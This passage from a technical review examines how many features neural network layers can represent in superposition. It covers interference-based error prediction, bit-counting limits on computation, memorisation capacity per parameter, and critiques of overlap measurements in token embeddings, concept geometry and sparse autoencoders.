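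The score predicts whether an individual question is answered correctly, but only weakly. On the multihop task, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Grouping questions with similar scores strengthened the correlation with accuracy to about −0.86, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation in difficulty that comes from other causes.

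Lu and colleagues could check other explanations because they knew all of SCAN's training data. The relationship mostly persisted among commands of the same length, although it was weaker for commands with only two concepts. In 11 of 13 settings, the interference score predicted errors better than how often the concepts appeared in training, separately or together.

They also trained models on identical data with different random starting points and compared how well the models' rankings predicted one another's errors. On average, a model's own ranking came 42nd out of 75 when ordered from worst to best at predicting its errors, compared with 38th expected by chance. This shows that some of the signal is specific to each model, but the difference is small, so most of the signal probably comes from the shared data.

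These are ordinary questions, unlike the attacks discussed earlier, which were optimised to cause errors. If feature directions were random, two features in a model of this size would barely interfere with each other, and the small differences in their overlap should not predict failures. If the interference explanation is right, typical-case estimates are too optimistic for inputs that combine related features. If such features overlap by 0.1 on average, five active ones are enough to raise the readout of an absent related feature to 1/2, whereas random directions in the million-feature layer allow 37 active features on a typical input.

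The results do not contradict those of Prieto and colleagues. A network that uses "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas" will do well on most texts but badly when it has to tell the two apart. On two of the additional models, accuracy on the multihop questions with the highest scores was slightly above the overall trend. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of that overlap may be constructive, but leave open how to tell in advance whether a given pair's overlap will be.

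### Whether the angles measure features

An activation vector contains every feature active at that point, not just the concept a researcher wants to measure. Suppose two prompts each activate one feature of their own and one they share, such as the question format. Even if all three features have perpendicular directions and equal strengths, the two activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/2.

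This problem was large enough to reverse the multihop result. In the raw activations, higher interference scores went with more correct answers (a correlation of +0.18). Lu and colleagues obtained −0.21 only after grouping the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. The correction is well justified because higher scores already went with lower accuracy within individual groups, and differences between the groups had hidden this. But it also shows that an angle between activations can depend as much on how researchers process them as on the features.

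The semantic axes have a similar weakness. Subtracting "ugly" from "beautiful" removes what the two words share, but the result may still include goodness, because beautiful things are usually also good. If beauty and goodness were perpendicular features and the beautiful–ugly axis contained both equally, its cosine similarity with a pure good–bad axis would be 0.71. Steering with this axis would also add goodness and change the model's answers about it, so steering can't settle whether the axis is a single feature. The human ratings confirm that the axes capture meaning, but not that each one corresponds to a single feature.

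Even a real overlap between features need not cause errors, since suitable probes can still read the almost parallel features that Garg and colleagues constructed. Shi and colleagues distinguish between decoding a feature from the activations, identifying its direction correctly, and showing that the network uses it. Angles and correlations with errors do not show that the network uses a feature.

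A causal test would change only the overlap between two features and check whether the errors change. Lu and colleagues did not do this. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) comes closer for speech. It identifies 15 dimensions that encode which language a speaker is using and shifts recordings in one language towards another along them. The models then make the same kinds of errors that the study was designed to explain, and the single direction between the two languages produces 97% of the loss. This shows that language information causes the errors, but it does not test overlap itself.

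Models can also fail to combine skills for reasons unrelated to overlapping features. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines short blocks of learned input vectors, each of which makes a language model perform one operation, such as shifting a row of digits. When a model had to apply two of these skills in one step, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with at least 88.2% when it applied them in two separate steps. But in 63 of 66 cases, an empty gap of 20 positions between a digit skill and the digits was enough to suppress the skill, even though the gap contained nothing that could interfere. Tests on the models' internal activity did not identify a common cause for the failures.

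### Why there is no capacity formula yet

The worst-case and typical-case views provide formulas in d, m and k, but the structured view does not, because its answer depends on which features occur together and which of them a network has to keep apart for a task. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say in general when a network will use constructive interference and when it will filter interference out.

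It isn't clear whether correlations increase or reduce capacity. They helped the autoencoders reconstruct words, but *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) reports that they reduce capacity in a network that stores whole patterns and retrieves them later. At the same average distance between patterns, the network could store fewer images of handwritten digits than artificial patterns. The network has to tell similar patterns apart to retrieve them, so what they have in common is of little use.

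Correlations also make the number of features less meaningful. Suppose the million features fell into 4,096 groups, and all the features in a group were always active together at the same strength. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could give each group its own perpendicular direction and read every feature perfectly, no matter how many were active. The usual count would be a million features, even though the layer would represent only 4,096 different quantities.

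A better formula might count the independent ways features vary. Prieto and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in their data. But the remaining 5% could include rare combinations of features, such as Christmas without December, and whether a layer has enough capacity may depend on those cases.

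## The view that computation and parameters set the limit

So far, the question has been what one activation vector can hold. But a network also has to compute its features, and its weights can store only a limited amount of information about which inputs to combine.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses this to derive a limit that grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, whereas the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

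### Counting the possible functions

In their main problem, a layer receives m binary features in superposition, at most two of them active. It must output m′ new features, each the AND of two inputs, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. The outputs are also in superposition, so another layer can take them as its inputs. The list of pairs is arbitrary, and its order matters. One architecture must be able to handle any list by changing only its weights.

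If it takes B bits to write down the weights, they have at most 2ᴮ different settings, so the architecture can handle at most 2ᴮ lists. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs, and picking one of them takes about 39 bits. An arbitrary list of m′ pairs therefore takes about 39m′ bits. In general, the weights need on the order of

m′ log m′

bits. Now suppose that the network has d neurons per layer, a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight. The number of bits available then grows with d², so m′ can be at most on the order of

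d²/log d

For d = 4,096, this formula gives about two million with the natural logarithm and 1.4 million with the base-2 logarithm. The proof does not specify the constant, so neither number is a prediction.

Counting bits gives a firmer limit. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, which at 16 bits each hold 268 million bits, enough to specify 6.9 million pairs. A full transformer layer of the GPT-2 type has about 12 times as many weights (12d²), which raises the limit to 83 million pairs. That is still far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions that fit into the same space if overlaps of 0.2 are allowed.

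The argument does not depend on the activation functions or on how the neurons are connected. It would apply equally to a program that is not a neural network.

### Errors and arbitrary choices

The bound also holds if the network makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit prove this by imagining that Alice wants to send Bob a message. She picks the list of pairs that stands for her message and sends him the weights of a network that computes it. Bob runs the network on a set of test inputs, works out the list from the outputs, and looks up the message. Arbitrary messages can't be compressed, so the weights must be about as long as the message.

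If the network gets a fraction δ of the test inputs wrong, Bob sees a distorted version of the list. Alice can make up for this by using only lists that differ on more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs, so that the list closest to what Bob sees is always the right one. This is how an error-correcting code works, and it succeeds for any δ below 1/2.

Allowing errors on 10% of the test inputs lowers the required number of bits by only 21%, because at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! orderings remain usable even if the million pairs are fixed and only their order varies.

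This makes the bound much harder to dismiss than the k² bound on linear readout, which rests on rare combinations of features. But the test inputs are not typical either, because there is one for each pair on the list, with exactly those two features active. Shi and colleagues point out that without these inputs, a network could pass by always outputting zero. With a million outputs, zero would be correct for 99.9998% of all possible pairs of active features.

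The more important assumption is that the list is arbitrary. Some lists are easy to describe, such as one that pairs every feature with the next. The proof shows that almost all lists need long descriptions, but not that any particular list does. The combinations useful for understanding text are surely not chosen at random from 500 billion pairs, so a trained network may specify them with far fewer bits.

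The order of the outputs also accounts for about half the bits. If any order will do, a list of a million pairs takes about 20 bits per pair instead of 39. If errors are allowed as well, Adler and Shavit can prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to m′, without a logarithmic factor. They acknowledge that their main bound may overstate the limits in such cases.

They also suggest how the argument might extend to language models. If training on differently scrambled versions of a text with r words always gave clearly different models, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove that training would have this effect.

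### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any list of pairs exactly. Its basic method gives each output its own channel:

- Estimate the value of each input feature from the superposed vector.
- Assign a small random set of neurons to each output, and send both of its inputs to that set with a bias of −1. The ReLU then gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.
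- Average over each set. The sets for different outputs overlap a little, but the average stays close to the correct value.
- Put the results back into superposition and remove the remaining noise with a threshold.

The long intermediate lists of features never appear when the network runs, because consecutive linear steps can be multiplied together in advance into d × d matrices.

Channels of this kind interfere too much when one input feeds many outputs. For inputs that feed more than m′^(1/4) outputs, or about 32 when m′ is a million, the construction assigns sets of neurons to the inputs instead. Pairs with one input above this threshold and one below it need another method.

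The complete network needs on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, while the lower bound is on the order of √(m′ log m′). Ignoring constants, these are about 13,800 and 3,700 neurons for a million outputs. A layer with 4,096 neurons falls between them, so these bounds do not show whether it could compute a million arbitrary pairs.

The construction makes no errors, so many such layers can be stacked. But it assumes that at most two inputs are active. For k active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor on the order of k · 2ᵏ · log m. With 100 active features, 2ᵏ alone is about 10³⁰, so the guarantee is useless in practice for the number of features that sparse autoencoders find on a token.

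### Computing every pair at once

A different task allows far more outputs. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) compute the AND of every pair of inputs, so no list of pairs has to be specified. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a pair, they average the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes make these neurons fire too, but this is rare if few inputs are active.

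This takes about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the inputs are in superposition. Since m inputs have about m²/2 pairs, d neurons make on the order of d⁴ ANDs readable, far more than d²/log d. The results don't conflict, because a network that always computes the same list of ANDs needs no bits to specify the list. The readout weights for each pair are outside the network, so they don't count towards its size. A next layer of ordinary width could use only a small selection of these ANDs, and specifying the selection would again take bits.

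Errors would build up if such layers followed one another directly. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers that clean up the encoding, which lets a network of width d imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 260,000 features per step. The necessary width also grows with the square of the number of active features, k, which contributes a factor of 10,000 when 100 features are active.

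The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and the last column treats k as fixed.

| Result | Task | Active features | Inputs handled correctly | Outputs from d neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Shavit, limit | Any ordered list of pairs | 2 | More than half of the test inputs | At most d² |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of pairs | 2 | All | d² |
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | Every pair, with separate readouts | k | All | d⁴ |
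| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | Any sparse logical circuit | k at every step | All but a negligible share | d^1.5 |

Borobia and colleagues attribute the near-quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's construction to the threshold it applies after every stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact readout cannot be the whole explanation, because a linear readout with an error below 1/2 also becomes exact when followed by a threshold. This seems right, because the tasks and the inputs covered also differ.

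For typical inputs, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a layer with random directions must be for every pairwise AND to be readable. Each pair has its own threshold neuron, and the k active features are chosen at random. With the best threshold, all the ANDs are very likely to be correct if

d > k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²

The formula becomes exact only as k and m grow large. For the million-feature layer, it gives a limit of about 24 active features, or about 17 if the threshold instead lies midway between the readouts for one and two active members. The comparable limit for reading the million features themselves was 37, so reading all 500 billion pairs only about halves the number of features that can be active.

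Li and colleagues also show that the limit depends on how success is defined. Requiring the average number of errors to vanish is stricter than requiring almost every input to be free of errors, and with the midway threshold it lowers the limit from 17 to 15. One feature with an unusually high readout can cause errors in many pairs at once, so a rare bad input adds a lot to the average.

### Whether training finds these circuits

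Some evidence suggests that training can find circuits of this kind in small networks. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Adler and others that found the output channels in the weights of networks trained on pairwise ANDs. The all-pairs circuits need even less training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a toy model trained on this task developed similar readouts even when its first layer was frozen at random values. A probe that detects "is in French and mentions a dog" may therefore have found a by-product of random weights that the network never uses.

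The training objective can determine whether a network computes in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 100 features and fewer than 100 neurons. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily, which moves the objective from the average case towards the worst case.

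An earlier experiment seemed to show computation in superposition with squared error. According to Shi and colleagues, a reanalysis found that its advantage came from an unintended linear mixture of the features in the target and disappeared once the mixture was removed.

### How many bits a parameter stores

The ceiling of 6.9 million pairs assumes that training can use all 16 bits of every weight. Experiments that measure how much a model has memorised suggest that training uses far fewer.

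In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They chose the birth dates, employers and other details at random, so they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though they had seen each useful fact 100 times.

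Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on data that contained no general rules to learn. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer bits, it must have memorised some of it. As the training set grew, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. They note that such measurements are lower bounds, since training may not find the best weights.

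Later measurements vary more. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method and measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model. On the same model, LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the rest of the model stays frozen, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. Adapters in the feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size in the attention layers. Stopping training at 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured values by 14–34%.

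*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. There is evidently no universal number of bits per parameter, since the result depends on the task and the training as well as on the number of parameters.

### Why width and parameters give different answers

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured width and parameters in the same experiment. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and searched for the smallest width at which a model could memorise all of them. For N facts, the smallest width closely followed

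d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A model only 19 dimensions wide memorised 49,920 facts. The number of facts therefore grew exponentially with the width, as expected under the view based on nearly perpendicular directions.

But every person, place or other entity in the data had its own vector in the model's table of tokens, so the table grew with the data. In the largest model, it held 99% of the parameters. The exponential growth is real, but it depends on this growing table. Counting all parameters, the six largest datasets amounted to 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the figure from 2024.

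In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of different tokens the facts used. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had far fewer rows and the model needed a width of 45. The number of bits per parameter varied much less, from about 2.2 in the first case to 1.8 in the second. The amount of information limits how few parameters the model can have, and the width it needs depends on where those parameters are.

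These results required unusually thorough training, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the necessary width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically. Poor tuning can therefore lead researchers to infer the wrong growth law as well as underestimate capacity.

The bits-per-parameter view uses the same kind of counting as Adler and Shavit's bound. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a network storing F facts needs at least F times the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, in bits, in its weights. It also constructs networks that store F facts using on the order of F log F parameters, and finds that this growth rate holds for vectors taken from the language model Qwen3-0.6B.

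### From bits to features

If each weight in the running example stores the measured 2 to 3.6 bits instead of 16, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can specify about 0.9 to 1.6 million arbitrary pairs, down from 6.9 million. This is an estimate rather than an impossibility bound, because better training might let each weight store more.

Converting bits into a number of features also requires knowing how many bits each feature takes. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters stores 16 billion bits. If each feature takes 39 bits, which is enough to specify an arbitrary pair from a million inputs, the model can store about 410 million features. If each feature instead needs its own direction, with 4,096 coordinates at 2 bits each, the model can store only about two million. Nobody has measured which number of bits per feature is closer to the truth.

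Some features probably need many more parameters than others. The experiments use random data so that nothing can be compressed, but real features have regularities. When Basareh and colleagues used relations that hold in both directions, such as "is a sibling of", models could memorise the same number of facts with a smaller width. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual samples until their capacity is full and then increasingly learn general patterns. A general pattern may take few bits to store and apply to millions of texts.

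The information stored in a network's weights also need not correspond to features. A person's birthday takes up space in the weights but may not have its own direction in any layer. Conversely, a probe can read every pairwise AND from a layer with random weights, which store nothing about the training data.

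## What the overlaps in trained language models look like

The views described so far imply different overlaps in a trained model. If its directions were random, the overlaps would centre on zero and have a typical size of 1/√d. If training packed the directions as tightly as possible, the average squared overlap would be about the same, but the rare large overlaps would be missing. If training placed related features close together, there would be more large overlaps than among random directions. Random vectors are therefore the baseline for any measurement, and comparing several published findings with that baseline changes how they are interpreted.

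Researchers have mostly measured overlaps between token vectors, because nobody has a list of a model's true features. A language model has an input matrix with one vector, called an embedding, for each token. It also has an output matrix with one vector per token, and the model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's output vector with the final activation. Some models use the same matrix for both. Vocabularies typically contain 30,000 or more tokens, many times the number of dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

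### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether overlaps could explain neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss (its average prediction error) falls smoothly as the model grows. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues by making some features more common than others. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and an active feature takes a random strength between 0 and 2. Their largest experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

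They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, the training penalty on large weights. With an ordinary penalty, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest ("weak superposition"). With a negative penalty, which pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, it stored all the features ("strong superposition").

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features:

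loss ≈ (4/3) · (sum of pᵢ over the dropped features)

The 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. How quickly the loss falls with width therefore depends on how common the dropped features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores the d most common ones, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

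Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, so the squared error depends on the squared overlaps. These average about 1/d at best when there are many more features than dimensions (d). Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, whether common features are slightly or much more frequent than rare ones. Liu and colleagues tested three very different frequency distributions and found exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, where 1 means the loss is proportional to 1/d.

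The networks represented the most frequent features, up to about d²/2 of them, with vectors slightly longer than 1. The average squared overlap among these vectors was close to the Welch bound, and in most runs their overlaps varied less than those of random vectors. The networks gave rarer features shorter vectors with larger overlaps, and in some runs these overlaps barely shrank as the width grew. When frequencies fell off steeply (α above about 1.5), the loss depended on the frequencies again and fell faster than 1/d.

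So training found better arrangements than chance in these small networks, at least for common features. In 4,096 dimensions, d²/2 is about 8.4 million, so if the pattern held at that width, a layer could arrange all million features in the running example this well. Liu and colleagues observed the pattern but did not derive it or test networks that wide.

### Overlaps and loss in four model families

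To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They measured the overlaps between output vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), which range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. Liu and colleagues describe these data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

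They did fit the models' losses, using the formula

loss = C/dᵃ + L₀

All models share C and a. L₀ is a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset, and covers errors that do not depend on model size, such as the uncertainty of language itself. The best fit had a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the inferred exponent is 0.88 ± 0.06. This is the published exponent for the number of parameters, 0.35, multiplied by 2.52, because the number of parameters in these models grows as d^2.52.

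A derivation connects the two measurements. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. If overlaps are small, one can expand this expression in powers of them. Liu and colleagues find that the main term that depends on width is proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps. Most of this sum comes from ordinary pairs rather than the few largest overlaps.

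The exponent alone doesn't establish that average overlaps matter more than the largest one, because the square of the largest overlap also falls as 1/d for a fixed number of random vectors. Better evidence comes from another toy-model result, in which the loss was proportional to k, the number of features active at once. This is expected if contributions from different features mostly cancel. If they all changed a readout in the same direction, the squared error would grow as k².

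The smooth decline also counts against the idea that models run out of nearly perpendicular directions. The number of available directions grows exponentially with width, so a shortage should disappear abruptly once a model is wide enough. A gradual decline proportional to 1/d looks more like noise that shrinks with width.

This evidence is limited because tokens are only stand-ins for features, and a model with 50,000 tokens may have millions of features in its middle layers. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of about 1/d, so the result is compatible with strong superposition but doesn't show that training arranged the vectors well.

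Averages are also almost useless for estimating the largest overlaps. If each of 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions overlapped with one other token by 0.7, the average squared overlap would rise by only 6%.

The loss exponents may have another explanation. Wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters, so any theory that predicts the usual improvement with parameters will also predict an exponent near 0.9 for width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in the layers rather than from representation. They expect this part to shrink at a similar rate, which would make the two parts hard to tell apart.

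### Token embeddings and the wrong formula

Guha measured overlaps between input embeddings in 45 open models and used them to estimate capacity. It is easy to combine a typical-case measurement with a worst-case formula, as this estimate does.

In 31 of the models, most overlaps were close to zero, with the distributions shifted slightly to the right and a longer tail on that side. Much of this tail comes from variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha regards such overlaps as meaningful. To measure only the incidental overlap between unrelated tokens, Guha set the tolerance ε at the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, which is 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B.

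Guha then put this tolerance into the formula for random directions, exp(dε²/C). The formula gives 8 directions with a standard constant and 277 with a constant fitted to random vectors, but Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training produces arrangements with far more directions than chance allows.

That conclusion does not follow, because the formula gives the number of directions possible when no pair overlaps by more than ε, and many pairs have overlaps more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, about 2.3% of pairs do. With 32,000 tokens, that is about 12 million pairs, or about 730 partners for each token.

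Applying the same procedure to random vectors makes the problem obvious. (The figures in this check are calculations, not results from Guha's paper.) Random overlaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so their score on Guha's statistic is 2/√d, or 0.031 in 4,096 dimensions. Substituting this for ε gives

exp(d · (2/√d)²/C) = exp(4/C)

The dimension cancels, so in a space of any size the formula would allow only 1.6 random vectors with the standard constant (C = 8), or 3.7 with the fitted one (C = 3.03). Yet drawing 32,000 random vectors, or a billion, does not change the expected score. The gap that Guha attributes to training therefore also appears in untrained vectors, where it is even larger.

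Guha also treats an existence guarantee as an upper limit, but neither version of the formula limits how many directions a model can contain. With the standard constant, the formula shows that at least 8 directions fit, which is consistent with a model that has 32,000. With the fitted constant, it describes how many random vectors one can draw before the largest overlap reaches ε.

By the same statistic, the embeddings of Llama 2 7B overlap about twice as much as random vectors. This fits Guha's observation that training largely preserves the random starting arrangement while adding a slight shift and a longer right tail. The table extends the comparison to other models. Its last two columns are calculated from the widths.

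| Model | Dimensions | Guha's statistic | Value for random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
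| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

All 45 models score higher than random vectors would. Guha reports that among the 31 models with low scores, wider models tend to score lower, and suggests that they may favour reliable readout over raw capacity. But random vectors also score lower in wider spaces, and the models' overlaps shrink less than width alone would predict. The four narrowest models in this group score 1.4 to 1.7 times as high as random vectors, and the seven widest score 2.0 to 4.5 times as high.

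Guha's final capacity estimates use formulas fitted to numerically optimised vectors instead of random ones. The estimate of 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B comes from a formula with four fitted constants. The simpler formula, with one constant, works out to 2.2 billion. Both fit the optimised sets almost equally well, but those sets contained at most 32,000 vectors, and the estimates extrapolate to more than a thousand times as many. The simpler formula's average error of 7.9% in ε is enough to change the count by a factor of about seven.

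Guha acknowledges much of this uncertainty, calling the two-standard-deviation threshold a heuristic and warning that absolute capacities are unreliable because they depend so strongly on ε. Guha also treats the step from embeddings to features as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by measuring overlaps in the middle layers. These caveats concern the size of the estimates, but the claim that training beats chance fails because the comparison with random vectors is missing.

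The typical-case estimate for the million-feature layer might have to come down if features did overlap as much as Llama 2's embeddings. If the overlaps averaged zero but varied twice as much as those of random directions, interference would have about four times the variance, and the limit on a typical input would fall from 37 active features to about nine. If the higher score came instead from a shift in the average, each active feature would add about 0.033 to every readout. A neuron's bias could subtract that shift as long as the number of active features stayed about the same.

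Guha's data also qualify the finding that average squared overlaps fall as 1/d. If the mean plus two standard deviations equals v, the average squared overlap must be at least v²/5. For the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, which use the same matrix for input and output, this minimum is 18 to 23 times 1/d.

If all the output vectors share a component, that component adds the same amount to every token's score and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these models need not make 20 times as many errors. Guha found average overlaps between 0.1 and 0.9 in models of this kind, so much of their overlap may come from a shared component. A fair test of the link between overlap and loss would remove that component first.

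### Geometry that random vectors reproduce

Missing baselines have also affected research on how models arrange concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argued that models encode hierarchies as right angles. Pushing a model's output from plants towards animals should not affect whether the animal is a mammal or a bird. Under idealised conditions, they proved that the vector for "animal" must then be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal":

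⟨a_animal, a_mammal − a_animal⟩ = 0

They tested this prediction on Gemma-2B's output vectors, which have 2,048 dimensions each and represent 256,000 tokens, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Before testing, they whitened the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. The predicted right angles appeared, and sets of related categories formed the corners of shapes such as triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

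Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same patterns in two cases where they should not exist: categories made of unrelated objects, and real categories with random output vectors in place of the trained ones. They attribute this to whitening, which makes almost everything in a high-dimensional space almost perpendicular.

Right angles can also come from the way categories are nested, even when the categories are meaningless. Replying to the criticism online, Park gave the example of a category containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a larger one that also includes "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose that all six word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that a category's vector is the average of its words. The larger category's vector has an inner product of 1/6 with both itself and the smaller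 category's vector, so the difference between the two vectors is exactly perpendicular to the larger category's vector.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper includes several. One replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, which produces angles far from 90°. This is a weak control because the random category's vector is part of both vectors being compared. If r and w are unrelated random vectors of equal length, the cosine between r and w − r is about −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of about 135°.

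Shuffling the token vectors among the words is a better control. When Park and colleagues did this, the right angles remained, as the calculation with nonsense categories predicts. They then estimated each category from its own random selection of 70% of its words, so the larger category's selection no longer included all of the smaller category's words. With this change, the shuffled vectors no longer formed right angles, but the original vectors still did.

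For the shuffled vectors, the simplified calculation gives a result similar to the cosine of −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention. With 70% samples of perpendicular word vectors, the cosine is between −0.14 and −0.24 if the smaller category contains a fifth to a half of the larger one's words. Real categories probably don't produce these negative cosines because their words share a component, which any large sample of those words will recover.

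The control supports the narrower claim that words in real categories share something that random vectors lack. The right angles in the first version were not evidence of training. For capacity, the overlaps matter more than the right angles. Vectors for neighbouring categories such as "mammal" and "bird" overlapped substantially in the original data but became nearly perpendicular after shuffling. Even "joy" and "sadness", which the critics had presented as perpendicular, overlapped by 0.22 when Park estimated both vectors, about ten times the typical overlap of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

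Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute the structure that survives to which words appear together. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with their distance in the hierarchy. They proved that this pattern makes word vectors separate broad categories before finer ones. In a small hierarchy of organisms, one direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

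The theory concerns word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence alone. Nava and Wyart confirmed the prediction in word2vec and found the same pattern in Gemma 2B's output vectors. A language model therefore needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this geometry. The overlaps still come from training, since random vectors contain no information about which words occur together. This supports the view that learned structure determines which features overlap.

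### Overlaps between autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders estimate feature directions from a model's activations, so they give a more direct measurement of how features overlap. Some of these directions overlap far more than chance could explain. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found features with nearly identical directions, meaning an overlap close to 1. For comparison, the largest overlap in an experiment in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) was 0.138 for a randomly generated set of directions and 0.071 for a structured set.

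Near-duplicates were most common among the features that contribute most to the activations, and these features are active much of the time. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, which had about 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some autoencoders.

Some overlaps are also close to −1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of frequently active features that point in nearly opposite directions. Such a pair resembles the opposite directions in the toy models. It may also be a single quantity that can be positive or negative, which the autoencoder has to split in two because its features cannot take negative values. In that case, counting two features would overstate how much the model represents.

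The same uncertainty applies to near-duplicates. The model may have two closely related features, or the autoencoder may have learned one feature twice. The measured overlaps are also partly a property of the autoencoder, because they change with settings that have nothing to do with the language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that the average overlap depends on how many features the autoencoder may use at once, and that the wrong number leads it to learn incorrect features. *Superposition Without Interference?* fine-tunes autoencoders with a penalty that pushes their directions apart.

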